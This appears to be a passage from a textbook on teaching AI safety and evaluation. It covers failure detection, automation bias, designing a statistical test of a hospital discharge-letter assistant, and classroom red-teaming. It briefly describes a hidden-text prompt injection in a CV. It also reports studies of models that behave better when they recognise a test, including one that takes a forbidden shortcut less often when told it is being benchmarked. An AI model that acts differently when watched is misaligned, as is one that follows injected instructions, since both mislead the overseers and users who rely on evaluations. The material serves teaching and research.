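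This kind of failure can stay hidden for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. With the model's 83% specificity, these figures imply that among 1,000 stays there would be about 66 sepsis cases, of which the model would catch 22 and miss 44, while raising about 159 false alarms. A validation like this shows that a model does poorly in a new place but doesn't identify the cause, and unfamiliar data is only one possibility. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and were in no position to notice the pattern, but they could have noticed that nobody had checked the model on patients like theirs.

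A model can also memorise parts of its training text, especially passages that are repeated often, and later reproduce them. The sign of leaked training data is a specific detail that the user did not supply and the model could not have looked up, such as a private person's phone number or a long passage in somebody else's distinctive wording. A hallucinated phone number looks just like a memorised one, so the number is evidence of a leak only if it turns out to be correct. Even then, the detail might have come from a file that the operator gave the tool, and that kind of leak needs a different fix.

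The hiring model that predicted who would stay for two years had a badly specified goal. So did a commercial algorithm that picked patients for extra care, according to an audit that Sánchez describes. Its developers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. When the auditors simulated a version that used a direct measure of illness, the proportion of Black patients it picked for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original model was accurate by the measure it had trained on, so a learner could not have found the flaw by checking its accuracy. A learner can spot this kind of flaw by looking for a target that stands in for the real aim and a group of people who score low on it for reasons unrelated to that aim.

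Manipulated inputs work because models can react to details that people overlook, and because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is given as the same kind of text. A job applicant might add a line to a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the model to rank this candidate first. A learner should be suspicious when the output follows an instruction the user never gave, or when it changes sharply after an edit that shouldn't matter.

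In all five cases, students can rarely recognise the failure from the output alone. They need something to compare it with, such as the patient's record, a description of the training data, the target the developers chose or the raw text of the CV. An exercise that shows only outputs mostly tests whether students can guess. How hard people find a task is also a poor guide to whether an AI system will fail at it, since these systems sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones.

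### Worrying about a risk by name

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) investigated whether students who worry about a named risk also recognise it in a realistic application. They surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in computer science and data science at a private American university. Participants rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also read ten descriptions of AI applications, none of which named a risk, and rated how risky each application seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it.

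Concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. (The paper also gives the second figure as 3.10, but the ten ratings average 2.98.) Concern about privacy, for example, was 3.98 when the survey named it and 3.14 for a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits.

Yu and colleagues matched each application to a named risk, and students' concern about the two differed by a statistically significant amount in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was bias in hiring, where students rated bias at 3.37 by name and a platform that ranks job applicants at 3.10 (p = 0.068). The gap was small mainly because bias worried students less than any other specific risk on the list. The platform came only fifth among the ten applications, so the small gap is weak evidence that students have learned to see bias in hiring tools.

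Students in computing and data science were more concerned about the named risks than the 23 students from other fields, but they did not rate the applications as significantly riskier and were more willing to adopt them. Yu and colleagues call this pattern "risk underappreciation" and suggest that familiarity with AI may make people feel more in control.

The study measured how risky students thought AI applications were, not whether they could detect a failure. No description had a correct rating, so a low rating was not necessarily a mistake. For example, an adaptive learning platform represented the risk of social inequality, and a student who thought it fairly harmless may have been right. The word "privacy" may also bring to mind every data scandal a student has heard of, while a smart-home assistant is a single product. A student who distrusted all AI could have given every application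 a 5 without seeing what might go wrong with any of them.

The results still fit the idea that a name prompts concern that an unlabelled case does not. A better test would give some students a description with a planted flaw and others the same description without it. If the two groups rated the risk about equally, the students would not have noticed the flaw. (Scoring such a test is a question of assessment.)

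### Reading about past incidents

Many teachers try to help students recognise AI failures by having them read about real ones. Feffer and colleagues ran an early study of a class built around the AI Incident Database, which then held reports of more than 400 incidents. The students were taking a graduate elective on the social and ethical side of machine learning, and most had no previous training in AI ethics.

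The activity took one 80-minute class, with a questionnaire before and after:

1. Students answered questions about their background, their interests and the value they considered most urgent for responsible use of machine learning.
2. The instructor introduced the database and gave each student a different page of ten incidents.
3. Each student chose one incident and noted the source of the story, the area of use, what went wrong, who was responsible, who suffered harm and how the matter ended.
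4. Teams of four looked for a recent incident that the database lacked and submitted a report on it.
5. The class discussed the database's limitations.
6. Within three days, students answered the second questionnaire, which repeated the question about the most urgent value.

Thirty students completed both questionnaires. Twelve of them changed their answer about the most urgent value.

| Most urgent value | Before | After |
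|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

The shift towards safety and accountability was not statistically significant (p = 0.22 on one test and 0.34 on another). The study had no control group, so some students might have changed their answers anyway, or because of what their teammates said. Feffer and colleagues suspect that the contents of the database explain the shift. They classified 16 of the 31 incidents that students chose as concerning safety and only 8 as concerning fairness. The reports also seldom described serious consequences for those responsible, which may be why more students chose accountability. If so, a different collection of incidents could have changed students' answers in a different way.

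The questionnaires measured students' priorities, not their ability to spot a failure. Every incident in the database was already labelled a "failure". Students did practise describing what had gone wrong, in short answers that ranged from "inaccuracy" to "adversarial attack". The team task came closer to real detection, but if a team found its incident in a news story, someone else had already noticed the problem.

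The class probably widened the range of failures that students could imagine. Two-thirds said it had increased their motivation for the course, and one wrote that incidents had happened in industries where they did not expect them. Another student wanted to learn "ways to identify incidents". Students could practise this with the same database. The teacher could describe each system as it stood the day before its incident, mix in some systems that worked, and ask students which ones they would worry about and why.

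### Practising on an AI that makes mistakes

Practice with feedback seems a more direct way to teach detection, but the results so far are discouraging. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this approach on 234 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a hotel review came from a real guest, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict, with ten words highlighted to explain it. Their second decision was final. The AI was right about eight of every ten reviews.

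Participants judged ten reviews, had a training session and then judged ten more. In the training session, they "debugged" the AI on eight other reviews by correcting its highlights and saying whether its verdict was right. They received feedback after each review. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

He and colleagues looked at two kinds of disagreement between a participant's first decision and the AI's verdict:

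- When the participant was wrong and the AI was right, how often did the participant switch?
- When the participant was right and the AI was wrong, how often did the participant stand firm?

Someone who gets better at recognising errors should improve on at least one measure without getting worse on the other. Someone who only becomes more distrustful will stand firm more often but switch less often.

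After the training, participants switched to correct advice in 30% of cases, down from 38%, and resisted wrong advice in 61% of cases, down from 64%. Their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, although they could have scored 80% by accepting all of the AI's advice. Participants also underestimated the AI, guessing on average that it had been right about 60% of the time.

He and colleagues think that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses may have put people off it. The design of the training supports this, because participants practised on a much less accurate AI than the one they had to judge. Half of the verdicts in the debugging session were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. But the experiment does not show that the training did harm. The change from the first ten reviews to the second ten did not differ significantly between the four groups (three with training and one without),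 so tiredness could account for some of the drop, as participants spent an average of 51 minutes on the study.

Hotel reviews are also not well suited to teaching recognition. Participants had guidelines but no record to check a review against, and some of the feedback was about highlighted words like "Monaco" and "the". Students comparing a discharge letter with a patient's record have much better evidence, so training might help them more.

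Teachers could instead explain how machine learning works. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied this kind of teaching with non-specialists in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. How well it helps people recognise failures probably depends on how specific it is. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. In another study they review, people who received descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors in three areas.

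That is the most encouraging result for teachers, but the participants were given a description of the failure pattern. Students will go on to use tools for which nobody has written such a description, and an existing description may become wrong when the developer updates the model. A course would have to teach students to find the pattern themselves, which the study did not test.

Simply showing people errors has a less targeted effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They could then bid money to use the tool on further tasks, earning $0.50 whenever it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21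 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

So people responded to the number of errors, which is reasonable. But these averages do not show whether participants learned which diagrams to avoid, and learning that would be closer to recognising how the tool fails. The result also suggests that people will rely more on better tools, and perhaps check them less, so the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

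### Bad advice to trained and experienced people

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial relevant to whether a longer course protects people better than a short exercise. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the physicians had access to unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

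About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-listed diagnosis was also correct less often among physicians given flawed suggestions (76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%).

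The trial shows that bad advice could still mislead these physicians after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, it does not show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

The 14-point difference also overstates how far the errors misled people. The comparison group had error-free suggestions for all six cases. A physician who spotted every planted error would have had useful suggestions for only three, and might well have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

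The same problem affects a study of 27 radiologists, which Sánchez also reviews. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

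Lost help alone is unlikely to explain drops this large. Still, the figures are a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions, the error rate was far higher than that of tools in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

A smaller study did compare readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. They seem to have taken the absence of a flag as reassurance. As with the San Diego summary that didn't mention a possible kidney transplant, the AI's error was an omission, so readers had no visible mistake to question. The 60 cases were chosen to include many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary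 screening.

Experience gave the radiologists some protection, which suggests that recognising errors depends partly on knowing the subject. A safety course can teach a student to check a summary's account of a heart valve against the cardiology note, but not to tell from a scan that the note itself is wrong. AI use might also weaken this knowledge. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the mix of patients could also explain the decline.

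Some of the difficulty in judging AI advice has little to do with AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. If people defer to advice in general, lessons on how language models work will address only part of the problem. Having students write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, and then explain any change, may help more. However, participants in the hotel review experiment also decided alone first and still had trouble telling good advice from bad.

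### Deciding what to check

People who can recognise an AI system's errors still have to look for them. *From AI literacy to cognitive AI safety* (2026) examines whether students who know more about AI also use it more safely. It introduces a questionnaire for "cognitive AI safety" whose three parts cover, roughly, watchfulness about what is true ("epistemic vigilance"), continuing to use one's own judgment ("cognitive agency") and coping when the tool fails ("failure resilience"). The questionnaire was developed with 311 university students, and data from another 241 people supported a revised version with 11 items.

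Students with higher AI literacy scored higher on cognitive AI safety, but literacy explained only a modest part of the differences in their scores. The questionnaire also relies on self-report, so a student can sincerely claim to be vigilant and still miss a wrong dose in a discharge letter.

The researchers then interviewed 12 highly AI-literate people about how they used AI in academic work. The interviewees did not always verify its output. Whether they checked depended on the stakes, their familiarity with the subject, the effort involved and whether they would be personally accountable for the result.

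Nobody has time to verify every sentence, so it can be sensible to check selectively, such as by checking a dose before a patient's address. It is more worrying when people skip a claim because it is hard to check, since the model may also have got that claim wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Teachers can make checking easier by showing students where to find the right source quickly. Students also need to know which claims are most likely to be wrong, or their choice of what to check will be little better than chance.

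Watching people work may reveal more than a questionnaire about whether they check an AI system's output. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people who used a language model into which researchers had inserted plausible falsehoods. Their tasks included summarising an article and planning a trip. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly at the start. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it, so they may have sensed a problem without following it up.

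A teacher could then return to the ten discharge letters and give students time to check only three claims in each. Students who check the diagnosis, the dose and the date of the next appointment have a fair chance of finding an error that matters, while those who check the first three sentences may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the letter is sound.

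## Planning a test of an AI system

A doctor can check whether a single discharge letter is safe to send, but a hospital that wants an AI assistant to draft all its letters has to know how often the assistant makes mistakes, and for which patients. To find out, a student has to state what might go wrong, identify the people it could harm, choose cases that represent real use, set a measure and a pass mark in advance, run the test, and state what cannot be concluded from the result.

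A hypothetical hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year and is considering an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary, the letter that tells the family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. A hospital doctor will review each draft, but busy doctors miss things, so the hospital wants to know how good the uncorrected drafts are.

### From a worry to a hypothesis

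A risk hypothesis specifies a failure, the circumstances in which it is likely and the harm that would follow. For example, when a patient's medicines change during the stay, the draft may list a drug that the hospital stopped, and the family doctor may go on prescribing it. A student can test this hypothesis by comparing each draft with the final medicines chart, and the results could count against it. A student might begin with only a general worry that the drafts will be unreliable, but no test could settle that without first specifying which errors matter and where to look for them.

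*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Microsoft looks for failures. It recommends starting from harm that could occur in the real world and working backwards to its possible causes. It helps to ask what the system can do and where people use it. In one of the paper's examples, the same language model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, where much more is at stake. The system's capabilities also limit which hypotheses need testing. The student needn't test whether the assistant orders the wrong drug if it can only draft text, but should add that hypothesis if the vendor later connects it to the hospital pharmacy.

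A wrong letter puts the patient at risk, and a family doctor who acts on it may also face a complaint. Patients who take a dozen medicines are more exposed than others, as are those who speak through an interpreter and may have less detailed notes. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend consulting people outside the organisation that develops a system, partly because they can reveal harms before it goes into use. They cite a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, in which consultation begins with working out which groups the system is most likely to harm. Our student could ask a few family doctors which errors in discharge letters have caused them the most trouble. The doctors might mention something that wasn't on the list, such as a blood test that nobody knew was due.

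### Choosing the letters

The simplest way to get realistic cases is to reuse real ones. The student randomly selects 300 discharges from the last three months and gives the assistant each record as it stood just before the patient left, without the letter the doctor wrote.

OpenAI uses a similar method, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, replaced the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared these forecasts with forecasts from difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 comparisons, the real rate of some misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The random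 conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. The number of comparisons is small and OpenAI was testing its own method, but the result makes sense because a collection of difficult prompts contains no information about how often users write such prompts.

A random sample represents only the records it could have included. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process, and they say their estimates best represent the remaining conversations. If the hospital left out records that contain scanned letters from other hospitals, it would probably exclude many of the patients with the longest and most complicated histories.

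Students will rarely have access to real patient records. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives some evidence that substitute data can still be useful. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent data. Invented patient records probably differ more from real ones than WildChat does from OpenAI's data, so a class that uses them will learn how to run a test but not much about the assistant.

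### Fixing the measure and the pass mark

The student next defines a *severe error*, for instance as a statement or omission that could lead the next doctor to give a harmful treatment or withhold a necessary one. Before reading each draft, two clinicians list the important facts in the record, since omissions are otherwise easy to overlook. They then grade the draft separately against the record, and a third clinician settles disagreements. The hospital decides that the system passes if the test rules out a severe-error rate above 1% with 95% confidence.

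All of this has to be in writing before anyone sees a draft. Otherwise, when the assistant gets a dose wrong, a manager who is keen to launch can decide that the error wasn't severe because the drug was mild. Even if the manager is sincere and right about that drug, almost any assistant will pass when the definition of a severe error changes after each result.

Williams and colleagues fixed their grading instructions before making forecasts and registered three hypotheses in advance. One was that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that each kind of misbehaviour stays as common as in the previous model. The paper reports that the results did not support this hypothesis (p = 0.66). If they had chosen a measure afterwards, they could have presented only the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, where their forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases.

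The 1% limit is partly a value judgment, and it helps to know how often doctors' own letters contain severe errors. The student could mix in letters written by doctors without telling the graders which are which. If 3% of the doctors' letters contain severe errors, an assistant with a rate of 1% would be an improvement, and waiting for 0.1% could leave patients worse off in the meantime.

### No severe errors in 300 letters

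Suppose the graders find no severe error in any of the 300 drafts. The assistant may still make them. If it gets a proportion *p* of letters severely wrong, the chance that any one letter is free of severe errors is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent letters, the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

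(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 letters the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation), so the assistant just passes.

The 1% bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. An assistant with a rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of doing this well. With 20,000 letters a year, the result is compatible with anything from no severely wrong letters a year to about 200. It does not establish a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that chance also depends on what the hospital knew about the assistant beforehand.

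Students should also work out in advance how often good and bad assistants would pass:

| True rate of severe errors | Chance of none in 300 letters |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

An assistant with a severe error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the hospital's limit, would still fail this test 45% of the time, because a single severe error raises the bound to about 1.6%. With 475 letters, the hospital could allow one severe error and keep the bound at 1%, and the same assistant would pass about 75% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require the graders to read 3,000 letters and find no severe errors.

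The calculation so far assumes that the graders catch every severe error. If they catch only 80%, the chance that a letter contains a severe error and they catch it is 0.8*p*. The clean result shows that 0.8*p* is at most about 1%, so *p* is at most about 1.25%. That is up to about 250 patients a year, and the assistant no longer passes.

The student can estimate what share of errors the graders catch by planting known errors in some extra drafts. If the graders catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but with so few planted errors the true share could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would raise the bound to 1.5%. Planted errors may also be easier to find than the assistant's own. A wrong dose stands out more than a missing sentence, so a student who plants only wrong doses will probably overestimate the share the graders catch.

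### When the letters are unrepresentative

The calculation assumes that the 300 letters resemble the ones the hospital will send. Suppose 70% of its patients are routine, and the assistant makes a severe error in 0.1% of their letters. The other 30% have long stays and many medicines, and the assistant makes a severe error in 5% of their letters. The overall rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%, or about 314 patients a year, so this assistant ought to fail the test.

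| Letters in the test | Chance of finding no severe error |
|---|---|
| 210 routine, 90 complicated (as in the hospital) | Under 1% |
| 285 routine, 15 complicated | 35% |
| 300 routine | 74% |

These figures assume perfect graders. A test on routine patients would probably find no errors, and a student applying the rule of three would then report an upper bound of 1% for an assistant whose real error rate is higher. The bound would be correct for routine patients, but the test would provide no information about the others. Testing more routine letters would lower the reported bound and make it more misleading.

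The mixed sample is not much better, because its fifteen clean letters about complicated patients rule out only a severe-error rate above 18% for that group. If the student thinks those patients are most at risk, they can deliberately test more of them, report a rate for each group, and weight the two rates by the groups' shares of real discharges to get an overall figure.

The letters must also be independent. Suppose the assistant's errors depend entirely on how a doctor writes notes, and all 300 records come from ten doctors. The student then has closer to ten observations than 300. Even if the test finds no errors, up to about a quarter of doctors could still have a style that causes them. Real data will usually fall between this case and full independence. Drawing records from many wards and doctors helps.

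### Benchmarks, red-teaming and observation

The 300-letter test is designed to estimate how often an error happens, and other questions need other methods. People compare systems with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures, and observation in use means watching what happens once people work with the system. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI similarly divides its own methods into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

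| Method | A question it can answer about the assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Which of three products leaves out the fewest facts on the same set of records? | Whether the order would be the same on this hospital's records |
| Red-teaming | Is there a kind of record that leads to a dangerous letter? | How often such records turn up |
| Observation in use | Do doctors correct the drafts on a busy ward? | Errors that nobody notices |

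Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and a hospital could reasonably use one to draw up a shortlist. However, Schwartz and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot account for how people interpret an output and act on it. Scores can also be too high if the test material has leaked into a model's training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms people already know about, whereas a red team can find a new kind of harm and help design a measure for it.

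Red-teaming is useful for finding rare but very serious failures. If the assistant leaves a dangerous allergy out of one letter in 5,000, that will affect about four patients a year, but a random sample of 300 letters has only a 6% chance of including even one such letter. OpenAI notes that even a run of a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million. The student would do better to write records in which the allergy appears in unusual places and check whether the assistant includes it in the letter.

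Observation is necessary because a test can differ from real use in ways nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues repeated their measurements after a release. One of their forecasts was that the new model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of their largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Something similar could happen at the hospital if the test used complete records but the last laboratory results are often still missing on the day of discharge.

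### Red-teaming as a class exercise

Red-teaming suits a classroom because students can do it in an afternoon and usually find a failure. The teacher chooses a system that the class has permission to probe and a harm that is safe to discuss, such as a draft that would mislead a family doctor about an invented patient. Each pair of students writes a record, notes what they expect to go wrong, and saves the exact input and output. They then run the same input again to see whether the failure recurs. Another pair judges the output without knowing what the first pair expected. At the end, the class groups the failures by type and picks one worth counting properly.

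Students can play ordinary users who run into failures by accident, rather than attackers. Microsoft's team plays both, and for a discharge assistant, ordinary users are probably more useful to imagine. Teachers can leave fixing the failures for another lesson. But students need to understand that 12 failures in 40 attempts does not mean the assistant fails 30% of the time, because they chose the attempts to make it fail.

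Students' findings also depend on what the teacher tells them to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that relied on automated attackers. Some instructions asked participants only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Some exercises lasted half an hour and others two weeks.

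They then tested the effect of the wording. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy), at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the general category, the next narrowed it to loss of life, and the most detailed also named a specific danger. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and tried them on five models, and another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. After removing faulty responses, they had 20,812 results.

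| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| General category of harm only | 18.3% |
| Narrower category | 16.1% |
| Specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The dip at the middle level of detail appeared only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm can make a model refuse, and that a narrow target can leave the attacker fewer approaches to try.

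Their conclusion about examples and definitions is less secure. They assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail experimentally, but whether the instructions had examples or a definition depended on which of the five originals they came from, and the originals also differed in other ways. In addition, the attackers were AI models, and nobody knows whether students would respond the same way. An attacker that copies an example may have a high success rate because it keeps finding the same failure, so a teacher who wants variety should count different types of failure.

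The choice of harm affected the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the choice of model. In the statistical analysis, switching to another kind of harm typically changed those odds by a factor of 1.24, and switching to another model by 1.31. So if a class told to look for wrong doses reports no privacy problems, the system may still have them. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing, or at least describing, the instructions with the results, which students can do by attaching theirs to the report. A teacher could also give half the class a broad brief and the other half a narrow one, then have them compare the problems they found.

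Teachers should also consider the effect on students when choosing which harm to test for. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing outputs.

### When the model can tell it is a test

A student who has done everything right so far might still get a clean result that doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI notes that models have become better at telling when they are being tested, which can distort the results. Monitoring models in use may not make up for this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. A test plan therefore has to check whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

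Recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it always does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that developers report far more about whether models recognise tests than about how this affects their behaviour. In an audit of its own model Claude Mythos 5.2, the AI company Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

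The effect can go either way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Stating that the agent was in a test made no significant difference. Stating a purpose for the test changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose and an incorrect one moved them in opposite directions.

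*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The Fable 5.2 results seem to contradict those of Hsu and Arnesen, but the two may be compatible, because the added line hints at what the test is for. peralice did the work in a couple of days, with a single task for this comparison, and calls it very tentative.

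The first precaution in testing the discharge assistant is to make the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all examples from traditional evaluations. Real records, with their abbreviations and typing mistakes, are therefore better than neat invented ones about a patient called "Test Patient". The prompt should be the one the hospital will use every day, with no mention of grading.

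The student can also run the same records twice, once normally and once with a line in the prompt stating that this is a test of accuracy. The student can then compare minor omissions, which are common enough to count. Severe errors are too rare, since finding none in 300 letters in both runs would reveal almost nothing. If the assistant leaves out noticeably less when the prompt mentions a test, the student has reason to distrust the original result. If it doesn't, some doubt remains, because the assistant may have detected the test both times.

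How much this matters depends on the failure. An agent can avoid a shortcut when a prompt suggests that someone is measuring its behaviour. An assistant that misreads a medicines chart may misread it in any setting, so the problem is probably smaller for discharge letters than for agents that can act on their own, but it may not be zero. If the assistant made severe errors twice as often in ordinary use as in the test, the upper bound of 1.25% would become 2.5%, or 500 patients a year. The hospital could look for such a gap by having the same graders apply the same definition of a severe error to a random sample of unedited drafts a month after launch.

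## Choosing and justifying a mitigation

The hospital's test could only rule out severe-error rates above 1.25%, but its limit is 1%. In 10,000 letters, about six months' worth, up to 125 drafts could contain a severe error. The student now has to recommend what to do. "A doctor will check every draft" is too vague, because a manager can't tell how many of those errors would still reach a family doctor.

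Proposing a mitigation means claiming that a specific change will lower a specific risk by a specific amount. For example, a student might claim that if the discharging doctor compares each draft with the record before signing it, the number of severe errors reaching family doctors will fall from at most 125 per 10,000 letters to at most 38. This assumes that the doctor will catch 70% of the errors. The real figure might be 40%, and the hospital can find out by planting errors in drafts. The student can give the amount as a range, or as a guess if they label it as one. If they can't even guess, they know what to measure next.

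### Which options to consider first

Workplace safety engineers rank their options in a *hierarchy of controls*. The version taught by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, building in protection, changing how people work and, last, giving them protective equipment. A quieter machine is better than earplugs because it also protects workers who forget to wear them.

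A similar order works for AI systems. The student first considers removing the hazard or limiting use, then changing the system, then adding human checks, and finally monitoring and incident response. Monitoring comes last because it usually helps only after something has gone wrong.

**Removing the hazard or limiting use.** The hospital could refuse the assistant or use it only for some patients. If the assistant makes severe errors in 0.1% of the 7,000 letters for routine patients and 5% of the 3,000 letters for complicated patients, it makes 7 errors in the first group and 150 in the second. Restricting it to routine patients removes the 150, but doctors then have to write the other 3,000 letters. If they make severe errors in 3% of them, that adds 90, and the total falls from 157 to 97. If their rate is above 5%, the restriction increases the number of severe errors.

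One option is to change the system so that ordinary software copies the medicines list straight from the final chart, instead of having the language model write it. The model then can't add a drug that the hospital has stopped, and this doesn't depend on the doctor being alert. The list will still be wrong if the chart is wrong, and the change does nothing about a missing blood test. The student should also test the system again afterwards, since fixing one error can cause another.

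**Human checks** rank lower because they depend on somebody paying attention every time. The British breast-screening readers caught a median of only 39% of the cancers their AI missed. At that rate, the hospital's doctors would let through 76 of the 125 severe errors instead of 38.

**Monitoring and incident response.** The hospital could grade a random sample of letters every month and give family doctors a number to call when a letter looks wrong. These measures don't protect the first patient affected by an error, but they can limit how many others are affected.

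The student doesn't have to adopt the highest option on the list. Deciding not to use the assistant also means giving up the time it saves, and a simple check may do more good than a redesign that takes much more work. The order is useful mainly because people tend to choose a human check first, as it requires no change to the product.

### Two checks on the same letters

Suppose the doctor's review does catch 70% of severe errors. It leaves 30% of 125, or about 38. The hospital considers adding a pharmacist, who catches 60% of severe errors when working alone. If the two checks are independent, the pharmacist also catches 60% of the errors that the doctor missed, and 15 remain:

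125 × (1 − 0.7) × (1 − 0.6) = 15

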